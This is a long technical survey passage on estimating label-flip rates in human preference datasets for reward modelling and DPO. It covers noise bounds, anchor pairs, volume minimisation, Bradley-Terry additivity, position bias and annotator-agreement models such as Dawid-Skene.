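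Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, describe the problem as one of too many degrees of freedom. They assume that similar examples have similar flip probabilities. This can stabilise an estimate, but it doesn't identify the noise without further information, because a flip probability of zero for every pair satisfies this assumption and still fits the data. Their method also selects examples whose labels it treats as clean, so identifying the noise must depend partly on the assumptions behind that selection.

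Pan and colleagues argue that noise in preference data typically depends on the pair, because complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. But disagreement alone isn't evidence of error, because an ambiguous prompt may have a clean preference close to ½.

### Bounds on the noise and the preference

Although q(z) doesn't determine the noise, it does limit it. Solving the mixing equation for η under symmetric noise below ½ gives

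η(z) = (q(z) − ε(z)) / (1 − 2ε(z)).

Since η can't be negative, ε can't exceed q. Since η can't exceed 1, q − ε can't exceed 1 − 2ε, which means that ε can't exceed 1 − q. Therefore

0 ≤ ε(z) ≤ min(q(z), 1 − q(z)).

For q = 0.74, the flip rate is at most 0.26 and the clean preference is between 0.74 and 1. The ranges are narrower for q = 0.97, where the flip rate is at most 0.03 and the clean preference is at least 0.97, so we know both quite well. They are wider for q = 0.55, where the flip rate can be as high as 0.45 and the clean preference can be anywhere from 0.55 to 1. When q is below ½, the clean preference lies between 0 and q.

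When q = 0.5, the formula gives η = 0.5 for every flip rate below 0.5, so we know the clean preference exactly but almost nothing about the noise. This is of little practical use because q is only an estimate. If the estimate is 0.50 and could be off by 0.02 in either direction, any clean preference from 0 to 1 is possible.

The bounds also limit the average noise in a dataset. For example, five pairs with q equal to 0.93, 0.74, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.12 have maximum flip rates of 0.07, 0.26, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.12, which average 0.24. If the flip rate can vary by pair, the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 0 to 24%.

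If all five pairs have the same flip rate, the most extreme pair sets the limit for all of them:

ε ≤ min over z of min(q(z), 1 − q(z)).

The pair with q = 0.93 limits ε to at most 0.07. The clean preference for the pair with q = 0.74 is then at most (0.74 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.14) = 0.78, so its range shrinks from 0.74–1 to 0.74–0.78. The range for the pair with q = 0.60 shrinks to 0.60–0.62. These ranges are narrower only because we assume that all pairs share one noise rate. If the most extreme pair were an anchor pair, meaning one with a unanimous clean preference, ε would be exactly 0.07, but the bound holds either way.

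The shared bound depends heavily on how well the developer has estimated the most extreme q. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.05 and the true maximum of q is 0.93. A model that has memorised its training labels might put the maximum at 0.99, which would lower the bound to 0.01 and exclude the true rate. A model that never predicts more than 0.85 would give a bound of 0.15, which is looser but still correct. Held-out estimates reduce the risk of overestimating the maximum, but the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large even when each one is unbiased.

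### What symmetric noise preserves

As shown earlier, symmetric noise below ½ weakens a preference without reversing it. This holds for each pair separately, so q(z) exceeds ½ exactly when η(z) does, even if the flip rate varies between pairs in an unknown way. Menon and colleagues prove the corresponding general result that the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones.

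They also derive how a classifier's mistakes affect its accuracy. Choosing the wrong side of a pair lowers expected accuracy by |2η − 1| on clean labels and by |2q − 1| on noisy ones. The second loss is 1 − 2ε times the first, so noisy labels understate the effect of mistakes. If no pair has a flip rate above ε_max, a model's shortfall from the best possible accuracy on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times its shortfall on noisy labels. That factor is 1.67 when ε_max is 0.2 and 10 when it is 0.45. A model that falls 2 percentage points short on noisy labels could fall up to 3.3 points short on clean labels when ε_max is 0.2, and up to 20 when it is 0.45.

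Menon and colleagues tested whether clean labels could be recovered for images of handwritten sixes and sevens. They flipped the labels of hard-to-distinguish digits more often, then trained an algorithm called Isotron, which fits a linear score and an increasing curve that converts scores to probabilities. When they flipped about 16% of the labels, Isotron classified 98.6% of the clean test images correctly. When they flipped about 45%, accuracy fell to 80.9%. In principle, the preferred side can be recovered at both noise levels, but finding it from a limited sample is much harder at the higher one. These digits also had a definite right answer, whereas many preference pairs have a clean preference near ½, where mistakes are easier to make but matter less.

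Symmetric noise does not preserve the strength of a preference. Menon and colleagues show that η exceeds a threshold t exactly when

q > t + ε(1 − 2t).

q is independent of the flip rate only at t = ½. Suppose a team wants to keep only the pairs where more than 80% of people would prefer y_a. The team needs the flip rates to apply this rule correctly, because the cutoff on q is 0.80 for pairs with no noise, 0.68 for pairs with a flip rate of 0.2, and 0.56 for pairs with a flip rate of 0.4.

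Noise can also change how pairs rank by preference strength. A pair with η = 0.9 and ε = 0.3 has q = 0.66, while one with η = 0.75 and ε = 0.05 has q = 0.725. The weaker preference looks stronger because its labels are cleaner. If every pair has the same flip rate, the ranking stays intact, since the noise shrinks every preference's distance from 1/2 by the same factor.

Menon and colleagues find that symmetric noise also preserves the ranking when it is highest for evenly balanced pairs and falls steadily as preferences get stronger. This pattern is plausible if people mostly make mistakes on close calls. It is less plausible if, as Xu and colleagues suggest, long answers tire the reader, because tired readers can often mislabel a pair of long answers even when one is clearly better.

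### When the two labels flip at different rates

If ε0 and ε1 differ, even the preferred side may be wrong. With the two rates adding up to less than 1, the clean preference is

η(z) = (q(z) − ε1(z)) / (1 − ε0(z) − ε1(z)).

Setting q to ½ gives the clean preference at which the recorded majority switches from one response to the other:

η = (½ − ε1) / (1 − ε0 − ε1).

For ε0 = 0.3 and ε1 = 0.1, the dividing line is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The noise reverses the majority for any pair with a clean preference between 0.50 and 0.67. For example, if 60% of people prefer y_a, then q = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46, and most labels favor y_b. Swapping the two rates moves the line to 0.33, so the noise reverses some majorities for y_b instead. The line stays at ½ only if the rates are equal.

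When ε0 is above ½, the line can move past 1. With ε0 = 0.6 and ε1 = 0.1, even a unanimous preference for y_a gives q = 0.4. These rates still satisfy the assumption that they add up to less than 1, so the assumption excludes the mirror solution but does not guarantee that the majority label is right.

A bias such as the preference for long answers described earlier can make the two rates differ even when the display order is random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that inconsistent ratings in its two datasets lean in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Symmetric error rates below ½ wouldn't change the majority in a large pool of raters. The result is only suggestive for preference pairs, because these were harm ratings,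 the majority in a smaller panel can change by chance, and the removed annotators may have held different views rather than made more mistakes.

With two rates, q also places much weaker limits on the noise. We can conclude only that ε0 is at most 1 − q and ε1 is at most q. When q = 0.74, the rates ε0 = 0.26 and ε1 = 0 give η = 1, while ε0 = 0 and ε1 = 0.74 give η = 0. Every value of η in between is also possible, so a 74% share of the labels does not narrow the range of η at all.

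If we know an upper bound on the noise rates, we can learn something about η from q. If both rates are below ½, η must be greater than 2q − 1, so y_a is certain to be the preferred response once q reaches 0.75. More generally, if neither rate exceeds c, y_a is the preferred response whenever q is above (1 + c)/2. A bound of 0.2 lowers this threshold to 0.6. This is why Yang and colleagues' image-classification method, mentioned earlier, needs an assumed upper bound on the noise. The bound has to come from outside the labels, and a developer who sets it too low will be confident about some pairs that the noise has reversed.

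Assuming that all pairs share the same two rates helps more. Every q must then lie between ε1 and 1 − ε0, the values it takes when the clean preference is 0 and 1. In the five-pair example, q runs from 0.12 to 0.93, so ε1 is at most 0.12 and ε0 is at most 0.07. The pair with q = 0.74 must then have a clean preference between 0.70 and 0.80, whereas without shared rates it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

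### The general result and ways around it

Label-noise researchers arrange the flip probabilities in a noise transition matrix, with one row or column for each clean label. Several papers state that this matrix is not identifiable from noisy labels alone when it can differ for every example. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give a two-label example similar to the one above. A unanimous preference with both flip rates at 0.3 gives a noisy probability of 0.7, and so does a preference of 0.7 with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.233. They note an exception when we already know that an example is an anchor, because its noisy probability then reveals the flip rate for its clean label.

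Most of this work is about classifying images, but the argument uses only the mixing equation, so it also applies to preference pairs. Recording ties as a third label wouldn't solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues construct a three-label example in which two transition matrices produce the same noisy probabilities, although the clean probability of the second label is 0.59 in one case and 0.70 in the other.

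Extra information can narrow the possibilities. A flip rate shared by many pairs can be estimated if some of them are anchor pairs, or if the clean preferences follow a known structure such as the Bradley-Terry model. Three independent noisy judgements of the same clean label can identify the flip probabilities of a single pair, under conditions that Liu and colleagues set out. Features of the prompt and responses can help if a developer assumes limits on how the noise depends on them. In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) add assumptions about how examples arise from their clean labels. They warn that the usual assumptions about noise are hard to verify from noisy data alone.

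## When can a single flip rate be estimated for the whole dataset?

If every pair has the same flip rate ε, a dataset of n pairs has n values of q(z) but n + 1 unknowns, which are ε and the clean preference for each pair. These values set an upper limit on ε, as shown above, but a developer can estimate ε only by also assuming something about the clean preferences.

### Anchor pairs

For symmetric noise, we can write the mixing equation as

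q(z) = ε + (1 − 2ε) η(z).

An anchor pair, whose clean preference is 0 or 1, has a q of exactly ε or 1 − ε, and no other pair can have a more extreme value. A developer who believes that the dataset contains an anchor pair doesn't need to know which pair it is. They can estimate q̂(z) for every pair, using a model that wasn't trained on the pair's label, and take the most extreme result:

ε̂ = min over z of min(q̂(z), 1 − q̂(z)).

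This is the same formula as the upper bound on a shared flip rate, but under the anchor assumption it gives an estimate. For the five pairs in the previous section, where q ran from 0.12 to 0.93, ε̂ is 0.07. If the two labels flip at different rates, estimating them requires an anchor pair for each label. For the same five pairs, the estimates are then ε̂0 = 1 − max q̂(z) = 0.07 and ε̂1 = min q̂(z) = 0.12.

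If the dataset has no anchor pair, the estimate is too high. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the strongest clean preference, η_max, is 0.95. The largest q is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so ε̂ is 0.14. In general, the estimate exceeds ε by (1 − 2ε)(1 − η_max). This excess is largest when there is no noise, so an error-free dataset with η_max = 0.95 would appear to have 5% noise. Correcting with an ε̂ that is too high also distorts the recovered preferences. At ε̂ = 0.14, the pair with q = 0.86 gets a recovered preference of 1, so its target margin is infinite instead of logit 0.95 = 2.94.

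Errors in q̂ usually make the estimated flip rate too low. Suppose 1,000 anchor pairs all have q = 0.9, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest estimate will be about 0.965 on average, which gives ε̂ = 0.035 instead of the true 0.1. More pairs make this bias worse, because the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher.

A common remedy is to replace the maximum with a high percentile. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) uses the 97th percentile when testing the anchor method. In the example, this would give ε̂ = 0.06, which is closer to 0.1 but still too low. If fewer than 3% of the pairs are anchors, however, the percentile can land on an ordinary pair and make the estimate too high again. The two biases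 may cancel, but a developer can't tell from the labels whether they have.

de Juan and colleagues also show how strongly the anchor method depends on an accurate q̂ at a single point. In the worst case, the error of q̂ shrinks only as n^(−α/(2α + d)), where d is the number of input features and α measures how smoothly q varies with them. With α = 1 and d = 16, halving the error takes about 260,000 times as much data. Language models represent text with thousands of features, although real preference data may be much easier than the worst case.

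### Do preference datasets contain anchors?

The Bradley-Terry model rules out exact anchor pairs, since σ never reaches 0 or 1 for finite rewards, but a near-anchor is good enough in practice. If the strongest clean preference is 0.99, a true flip rate of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.108. A preference of 0.99 requires a reward difference of 4.6, though, so one response has to be clearly better to almost everyone.

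Such pairs probably exist where one response answers a factual question correctly and the other is garbled. They should be rarer when both responses come from the same model, the setup that *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses. They should be rarer still for poems or personal advice, where people's tastes differ.

Even with true anchor pairs, the method measures the flip rate only on those pairs. If raters mislabel 3% of obvious pairs and 20% of close calls, ε̂ will be about 0.03. The pairs that make the best anchors are also the ones people are least likely to mislabel, unless the errors come from something like random clicking. The dataset alone can't establish whether the anchors are true or whether their flip rate applies to the other pairs.

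### Volume minimisation

Li and colleagues (2021), the source of the two-stage example above, use geometry instead of searching for anchor points. With C possible labels, an example's noisy label probabilities form a point in C-dimensional space. This point is a weighted average of the columns of the noise transition matrix, so the columns are the corners of a shape that encloses every example's point. With three labels, the shape is a triangle. Many larger shapes also enclose the points, so Li and colleagues look for the smallest one.

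Their method, VolMinNet, trains a network h to predict the clean label probabilities and learns the matrix T̂ at the same time. It minimises

average log loss of T̂h(x) on the noisy labels + λ log det(T̂).

The determinant det(T̂) measures the volume of the shape, and λ, which they set to 10⁻⁴, controls how strongly training favours a small volume. They prove that, with enough data, the smallest shape gives the true matrix if the clean probabilities are "sufficiently scattered", meaning they spread far enough towards the corners. With three or more labels, this condition can hold without any anchors.

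Li and colleagues tested VolMinNet on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They removed the 10% of images in each class that looked most like anchors, then flipped 45% of the labels to one particular wrong class. VolMinNet classified 84.5% of test images correctly, compared with 53.9% for a standard method that relies on anchors. All of their experiments used image datasets.

The advantage disappears for preference pairs, which have only two labels. The shape is then a line segment from ε1 to 1 − ε0, and the determinant is its length, 1 − ε0 − ε1. The shortest segment that contains every q(z) runs from the smallest q to the largest, which gives exactly the anchor estimates. The formal condition also reduces to the anchor condition, because when C = 2 the clean probabilities are sufficiently scattered only if some pair has η = 0 and another has η = 1. Li and colleagues claim a weaker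 requirement than anchors only for more than two classes.

Recording ties would give C = 3, but the condition would still be hard to meet. Among other things, there would have to be a pair for which at least two thirds of clean labels are ties. In the Rao-Kupper example from the discussion of ties, at most one third of labels are ties, however close the responses are.

### Using a group of pairs instead of one

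The method of de Juan and colleagues keeps the anchor idea but relies on a group of extreme pairs. Its simpler version works as follows for preference labels:

1. Split the noisy labels into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a model to score how likely a pair is to have the recorded label 0.
3. Rank the second half by this score. Among all top-ranked groups above a minimum size, choose the one with the highest share of recorded 0s.
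4. Use the share of recorded 1s in that group as ε̂0, then repeat the procedure for the other label to get ε̂1.

In their main experiments, the minimum group size is 1/200 of the full dataset. With 20,000 pairs, the second half has 10,000 and the group must have at least 100 pairs. If 12 of the top 100 pairs have the label 1, ε̂0 is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.03.

The main advantage of this method is that the model only has to rank pairs correctly. The estimate comes from counting labels, so an overconfident model does not affect it as long as the order is right. The same overconfidence would badly bias the anchor estimate, for example if a reward model gave 0.99 to pairs with q = 0.9.

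Missing anchors still cause a bias. If the average clean preference in the chosen group is 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the estimate is 0.14, as before. The bias can even be slightly larger than with a single pair, since the group's average preference can't exceed its maximum. de Juan and colleagues include this bias in their error bound, which for two labels and symmetric noise is

|ε̂ − ε| ≤ (2/(1 − 2ε)) (R + e) + √(2 log(2/δ)/m).

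The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a group chosen without looking at the m labels in it. R is the lowest share of clean 1s in any group that meets the size requirement, and e is how much the chosen group's share of recorded 1s exceeds that of the best possible group. If the dataset has no anchors, R stays above zero no matter how much data the developer collects.

The simpler version uses the same labels to choose the group and to estimate the noise, so its bound has to be looser. The bound's sampling term has a factor of 1,000 inside the square root and, at 95% confidence, falls below 0.1 only when the group has more than two million pairs. The guarantee is therefore almost uninformative for preference datasets of ordinary size. A second version has a much tighter bound, with a sampling term of about 0.12 for a group of 1,000. It trains a classifier to decide which pairs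 to accept, and repeats the training with about 20 different penalties for rejecting a pair. This takes little compute for the small models in the paper but a lot for reward models with billions of parameters.

Both versions usually performed well in tests with artificial noise. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 20% uniform noise, a neural network's average error per matrix entry was 0.010 with the anchor method, 0.008 with the ranking version and 0.004 with the second version. When the noise flipped 45% of labels to one particular wrong class, the errors were 0.016, 0.033 and 0.008, so the ranking version did worse than the anchor method it was meant to improve on. The other datasets, of photographs, letters and satellite measurements, each had at least six classes. Like the 2021 paper, this one includes no preference data.

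One of its diagnostics could still be useful for preferences. As the group grows, the share of recorded 0s fluctuates, settles near 1 − ε, then drops as weaker examples enter. de Juan and colleagues find this plateau on CIFAR-10, where many images have an obvious class. If preference strengths vary continuously, the share should fall steadily, with no plateau to estimate ε from. A clear plateau would be some evidence that the dataset contains a set of pairs on which nearly all annotators would agree.

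### Adding up Bradley-Terry rewards

Three responses to the same prompt can reveal the flip rate even without an anchor pair, provided that the clean preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. As noted earlier, reward differences in this model add up. For responses a, b and c, the clean odds therefore multiply:

odds_ac = odds_ab × odds_bc.

Symmetric noise breaks this relation, and correcting for the noise restores it only when ε is the true flip rate. For a candidate ε, the mixing equation gives clean odds of (q − ε)/(1 − q − ε).

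Suppose q_ab = q_bc = 0.74 and q_ac = 0.853. With ε = 0, the a-b and b-c comparisons each have odds of 2.85, and their product is 8.1, but the direct a-c comparison has odds of 5.8. With ε = 0.1, the odds for a-b and b-c are each 0.64/0.16 = 4, and their product is 16, which matches the direct odds of 0.753/0.047 = 16. With ε = 0.14, the correction is too large, and the direct odds of 102 exceed the product of 25.

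The earlier table listed several explanations for a pair with q = 0.74. If two such pairs link three responses, each explanation predicts a different result for the third comparison:

| Flip rate ε | η_ab and η_bc | Predicted q_ac |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.890 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.853 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.793 |
| 0.26 | 1 | 0.740 |

We can also solve for ε directly. Writing x = 2q − 1 for each comparison gives

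(1 − 2ε)² = x_ab x_bc x_ac / (x_ab + x_bc − x_ac).

Because of the square, ε and 1 − ε both solve the equation, so the developer still has to assume that ε is below ½. If two of the responses have equal rewards, the right-hand side becomes 0/0 and the comparison provides no information about the noise.

The estimate is also sensitive to errors in q. In the example, raising q_ac by 0.01 lowers ε̂ from 0.10 to 0.08. Estimating q_ac with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,250 independent labels. A developer would therefore need to combine many triples, for instance by fitting the rewards and one shared ε together.

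The estimates of q cannot come from an ordinary reward model or from DPO margins, because their log-odds always add up and the formula would return ε = 0 for any dataset. The developer needs repeated votes or a classifier that reads both responses together.

The estimated flip rate depends on the assumption that clean preferences follow the Bradley-Terry curve. If they follow the cumulative normal curve instead, which looks very similar, the estimate is too low. For example, with q_ab = q_bc = 0.74 and no noise, q_ac is 0.901, and the formula returns a flip rate of −0.04. The developer can tell that something is wrong, because a flip rate can't be negative. But with 4% noise, the same curve would produce an estimate below 1%, which looks reasonable.

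Disagreement between raters is a harder problem. If 90% of raters share one set of rewards, 10% have exactly opposite rewards, and nobody makes a mistake, then q = 0.9σ(r_a − r_b) + 0.1σ(r_b − r_a) for every pair. This is the mixing equation with ε = 0.1, so the additivity method would give an estimate of 10% noise, and correcting for it would remove the minority's preferences from the data. A real minority would rarely disagree about everything, but the example shows that disagreement can be counted as labeling error.

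The approach also needs at least three responses per prompt. With only two, some reward difference fits any value of q, whatever ε is. UltraFeedback originally had four responses per prompt, but the widely used binarized version keeps only two, so a developer who has only that version can't do the calculation. Having more responses may not help if a rater scores each one once and the dataset derives all the pairs from those scores. One bad score then affects every pair with that response, so the errors are not independent flips.

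### What random presentation order reveals

If raters see the two responses in random order, the better response appears first half the time. Let y_a be the response shown first. Averaged over the dataset, its clean chance of winning is then ½, and with the same two flip rates for every pair, its recorded win rate is

½(1 − ε0) + ½ε1 = ½ + (ε1 − ε0)/2.

A first-shown win rate of 54% therefore implies that ε1 − ε0 = 0.08. With 10,000 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error on this difference is about 0.02. The calculation needs no anchors or preference model, but it does require the display order, which is lost if the dataset simply lists the winner first in each pair.

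The first-shown win rate doesn't measure the level of noise. Flip rates of 0 and 0.08, 0.10 and 0.18, or 0.30 and 0.38 all give a win rate of 54%. A win rate of 50% shows only that the two flip rates are equal, which would also be true if raters clicked at random on every pair.

The two-rate model also predicts that, for any given pair, moving a response from second place to first raises its chance of being recorded as the winner by ε1 − ε0, whatever the clean preference is. A bias of 0.08 should add 8 percentage points on easy and hard pairs alike. This seems doubtful for human raters, who probably rely on position more when they can't tell the responses apart. A developer with labels for both display orders could test this prediction.

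### Replacing two flip rates with their average

Many methods assume a single flip rate, so it would be convenient if two rates could always be replaced with one. Liang and colleagues argued for this informally, as described earlier. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give a formal lemma. It states that the average loss under flip probabilities ε0 and ε1 equals the average loss under symmetric noise at the rate

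ε̄ = P(Y = 0) ε0 + P(Y = 1) ε1.

The lemma applies to any score that changes sign when the two responses swap places. Reward differences and DPO margins do this, but a classifier that takes both responses as a joint input may not. Both flip probabilities must also be below ½ and depend only on the clean label.

The proof in the appendix relies on the fact that swapping a pair's responses along with its label leaves the loss unchanged, because the label and the score both change sign. Swapping each pair with probability ½ makes the two clean labels equally common and gives both the same flip rate, ε̄. In the paper's illustration, 80% of clean labels favour the first response, ε0 is 0 and ε1 is 0.5, so ε̄ is 0.1.

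This argument establishes the average flip rate across the dataset, but symmetric noise also requires every pair to have that rate, ε̄. Swapping the responses after labelling can't ensure this, because it doesn't change what the rater saw. In the earlier pair, η = 0.4, ε0 = 0.05, ε1 = 0.35, and y_a always appears first. The lemma's rate is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.23. Symmetric noise at that rate would give q = 0.45, so training would favour y_b, but the actual q is 0.59, so training favours y_a. The two average losses differ, so the lemma fails for a dataset of such pairs even though they meet its stated conditions.

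The lemma holds when the display order is random, because every pair then has the same flip probability, (ε0 + ε1)/2, as in the earlier discussion of position bias. The first-shown win rate gives the difference between ε0 and ε1, so combining it with an estimate of their average gives both rates. For example, if the average is 0.14 and ε1 exceeds ε0 by 0.08, then ε0 = 0.10 and ε1 = 0.18.

Random order doesn't help with bias towards the source of a response, just as it doesn't help with length bias. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. If y_a is GPT-4's answer, then ε0 = 0 and ε1 = 1, which is outside the range their lemma allows. If GPT-4's answer is better 80% of the time, the average flip rate is only 0.2, but the labels contain no information about in which pairs GPT-3.5's answer was better.

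In the abstract of the journal version of *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still claim that we can treat asymmetric noise as symmetric. The training experiments in the 2025 version inject only symmetric noise, so they don't test this claim.

### Choosing the flip rate by validation

Some methods take the flip rate ε as an input. One is robust DPO, which corrects the DPO loss for flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows ε, and write that in practice they tune it by cross-validation. The developer trains a model for each candidate ε and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. If the held-out labels are noisy too, the choice of ε depends on how performance is measured.

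As shown earlier, ordinary log loss on noisy labels is lowest when a model predicts q rather than η. A developer who used it to choose ε would therefore pick ε = 0, which means no correction, however noisy the labels are.

Choosing ε by comparing the corrected losses leads to the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too large whatever the true rate is. For a pair with q = 0.74, the lowest average corrected loss is 0.57 at ε = 0, 0.50 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and zero at ε = 0.26. The loss falls because a larger ε implies a more one-sided clean preference, which is easier to predict.

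A fairer comparison adds the noise back by converting each model's prediction to ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u) before scoring it on the noisy labels. But if the model is flexible enough, every ε up to the upper bound then gives the same prediction of 0.74 and the same loss, so the loss still cannot identify ε. Any difference in loss between candidates must come from the model's restrictions on preferences, such as Bradley-Terry additivity, or from how training behaves with limited data.

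The signal from additivity can be very weak. In the three-response example with ε = 0.1, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model that assumes no noise has an average log loss only about 0.001 higher than that of the correct model. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take roughly 8,000 held-out labels, even if the three comparisons were equally common and there were no other source of error. By comparison, Nishimori and colleagues hold out 1,024 pairs from each of their language datasets.

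Held-out accuracy is a better criterion if the goal is a good model, because under symmetric noise the model with the highest expected accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest on clean labels. But the ε that produces the best model may not be the true flip rate. An ideal model would rank every pair correctly at any candidate ε that the bound allows. A real model may do better with the wrong ε if that value offsets a poor learning rate or too many training steps.

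A developer could instead have people or another language model compare the trained models' responses. These judgments are new preference labels with their own errors, and they may not distinguish between values of ε either. Nishimori and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, gave robust DPO the exact flip rate, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained model's responses with reference responses. Robust DPO's win rate was within half a percentage point of plain DPO's at every noise level. Since plain DPO is robust DPO with ε = 0, tuning ε by win rate would have given almost no reason to prefer the injected rate to zero.

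## What do repeated labels and known annotators add?

A developer with one label per pair can estimate the flip rate only by assuming something about the clean preferences, such as that they follow a Bradley-Terry reward model. With a second label on the same pairs, the developer can instead measure how often raters disagree. If they disagree only because of errors, the developer can calculate the flip rate from the disagreement rate.

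### Two raters

Suppose each pair has one right answer, and two raters each get it wrong with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Rearranging gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2A − 1, and for ε below ½

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The labellers for the 2022 instruction-following paper agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. With A = 0.73, the formula gives ε = 0.16, so about one label in six would be wrong. Two labels on each of 1,000 pairs are enough to estimate ε with a 95% margin of error of about 0.02.

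In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues derive the same relation for Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When both clean labels are equally common, κ = 2A − 1 and ε = (1 − √κ)/2. A developer can therefore estimate ε from a published kappa even if the individual votes are gone. The general method requires knowing the share of each clean label, which is often a problem in other fields, but in preference data each share is ½ if the two responses are in random order.

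The formula estimates the error rate of a single rater. If a dataset stores the majority vote of three raters who each have ε = 0.16, only about 7% of the stored labels are wrong. A developer who has all the votes can improve on this average by computing how likely each majority is to be right, which here is 84% for a two-to-one vote and 99% for a unanimous one.

If some pairs are harder than others, the formula underestimates the error rate, because errors cluster on the hard pairs and two raters are more likely to agree on the wrong label there. Suppose raters have an error rate of 0 on half of the pairs and 0.32 on the other half. The average error rate is still 0.16, but the agreement rate is 0.78 and the formula gives 0.12.

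Two raters may also differ in reliability, and the difference can't be determined from their agreement rate alone. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, for example, agreed about 63% of the time. That would happen if both groups had an error rate of about 25%, or if the researchers never made errors and the crowdworkers were wrong about 37% of the time.

### Three raters

A third rater removes this ambiguity. Let ρ_k be the reliability of annotator k, meaning the probability that they record the clean label. The agreement rate A_jk between annotators j and k then satisfies

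2A_jk − 1 = (2ρ_j − 1)(2ρ_k − 1).

Three annotators give three such equations, and combining them isolates each reliability:

(2ρ_1 − 1)² = (2A_12 − 1)(2A_13 − 1) / (2A_23 − 1).

For example, let A_12 = 0.74, A_13 = 0.66 and A_23 = 0.62. Then (2ρ_1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so ρ_1 = 0.9. Substituting this into the other equations gives ρ_2 = 0.8 and ρ_3 = 0.7, without comparing any label with a verified answer.

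Replacing every ρ_k with 1 − ρ_k leaves all three agreement rates unchanged, so the developer still has to rule out this second solution, for example by assuming that one of the three annotators is right more often than wrong. The estimate is also less precise than with two equal raters. If every two annotators share 1,000 pairs, the standard error of ρ_1 in the example is about 0.03. It grows quickly if two of the annotators barely agree more often than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. Bucarelli and colleagues extend the approach to annotators with different matrices by fitting all the agreement rates at once, and warn that the fit can get stuck in local minima.

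### The three-label theorem

The algebra above assumes that a rater is equally reliable whichever response is better. Liu and colleagues prove a more general result, in which ε0 and ε1 can differ and can change from pair to pair. Three noisy labels are both sufficient and necessary to identify ε0(z), ε1(z) and η(z), up to swapping the two clean labels, under these conditions:

- The three labels are independent of each other once the pair and its clean label are fixed.
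- All three have the same flip probabilities.
- The labels are informative, which for two classes means that ε0(z) + ε1(z) is not exactly 1.
- Both clean labels have a positive probability, so η(z) is neither 0 nor 1.

Two labels aren't enough because they provide only two numbers for three unknowns. If the labels are interchangeable, the chance that both are 0 and the chance that both are 1 fully describe the possible outcomes. With three labels, the number of 0s ranges from zero to three. The probabilities of these four outcomes must add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers, as many as there are unknowns.

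Liu and colleagues rely on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal from the 1970s to establish that the solution is unique, since having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee this. Each noisy label has a matrix with one row of label probabilities per clean label. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number r such that any r of its rows are linearly independent. With p noisy labels and C clean classes, the solution is unique, up to relabelling, if the Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2C + p − 1. Three informative binary labels meet this condition because each has a Kruskal rank of 2, which gives the required total of 6.

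The theorem assumes that the developer knows the probability of every combination of votes for a pair, but three votes on a pair are only one draw from those probabilities. In practice, the developer has to estimate them by pooling many pairs that share the same flip probabilities, or by training a model to predict the votes from the text.

A more serious problem for preference data is that the theorem requires all three raters to respond to the same clean label. With η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 again, three votes governed by one clean label are unanimous with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52%. But if people want different things, each rater has their own clean label, and the votes are three independent draws with q = 0.74. They are then unanimous with probability 0.74³ + 0.26³ = 42%. Every other combination of preference and noise with q = 0.74 also gives 42%, so only q can be estimated, however many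 votes are collected.

### Dawid-Skene and Crowd-BT

Real datasets have too many annotators for the three-rater formula. MultiPref has 227 annotators and 10,461 comparisons, with four labels per comparison. Any two annotators share only two or three comparisons on average, so their agreement rate is mostly due to chance. A model therefore has to combine the labels from all annotators.

The standard one is the Dawid-Skene model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1979. It gives each pair one hidden clean label and each annotator k their own flip probabilities, and treats the votes on a pair as independent given the clean label. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, fit a version of this model to preference data by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two calculations:

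1. Given the current flip probabilities, compute the probability of each clean label from the votes.
2. Given those probabilities, re-estimate each annotator's flip probabilities as the weighted share of their votes that depart from the clean label.

Weighting votes by annotator reliability can favor a label that the majority did not choose. Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses y_a, and two with a reliability of 0.6 choose y_b. If both clean labels are equally likely beforehand, the vote for y_a multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each vote for y_b divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The final odds are 4 to 1 for y_a.

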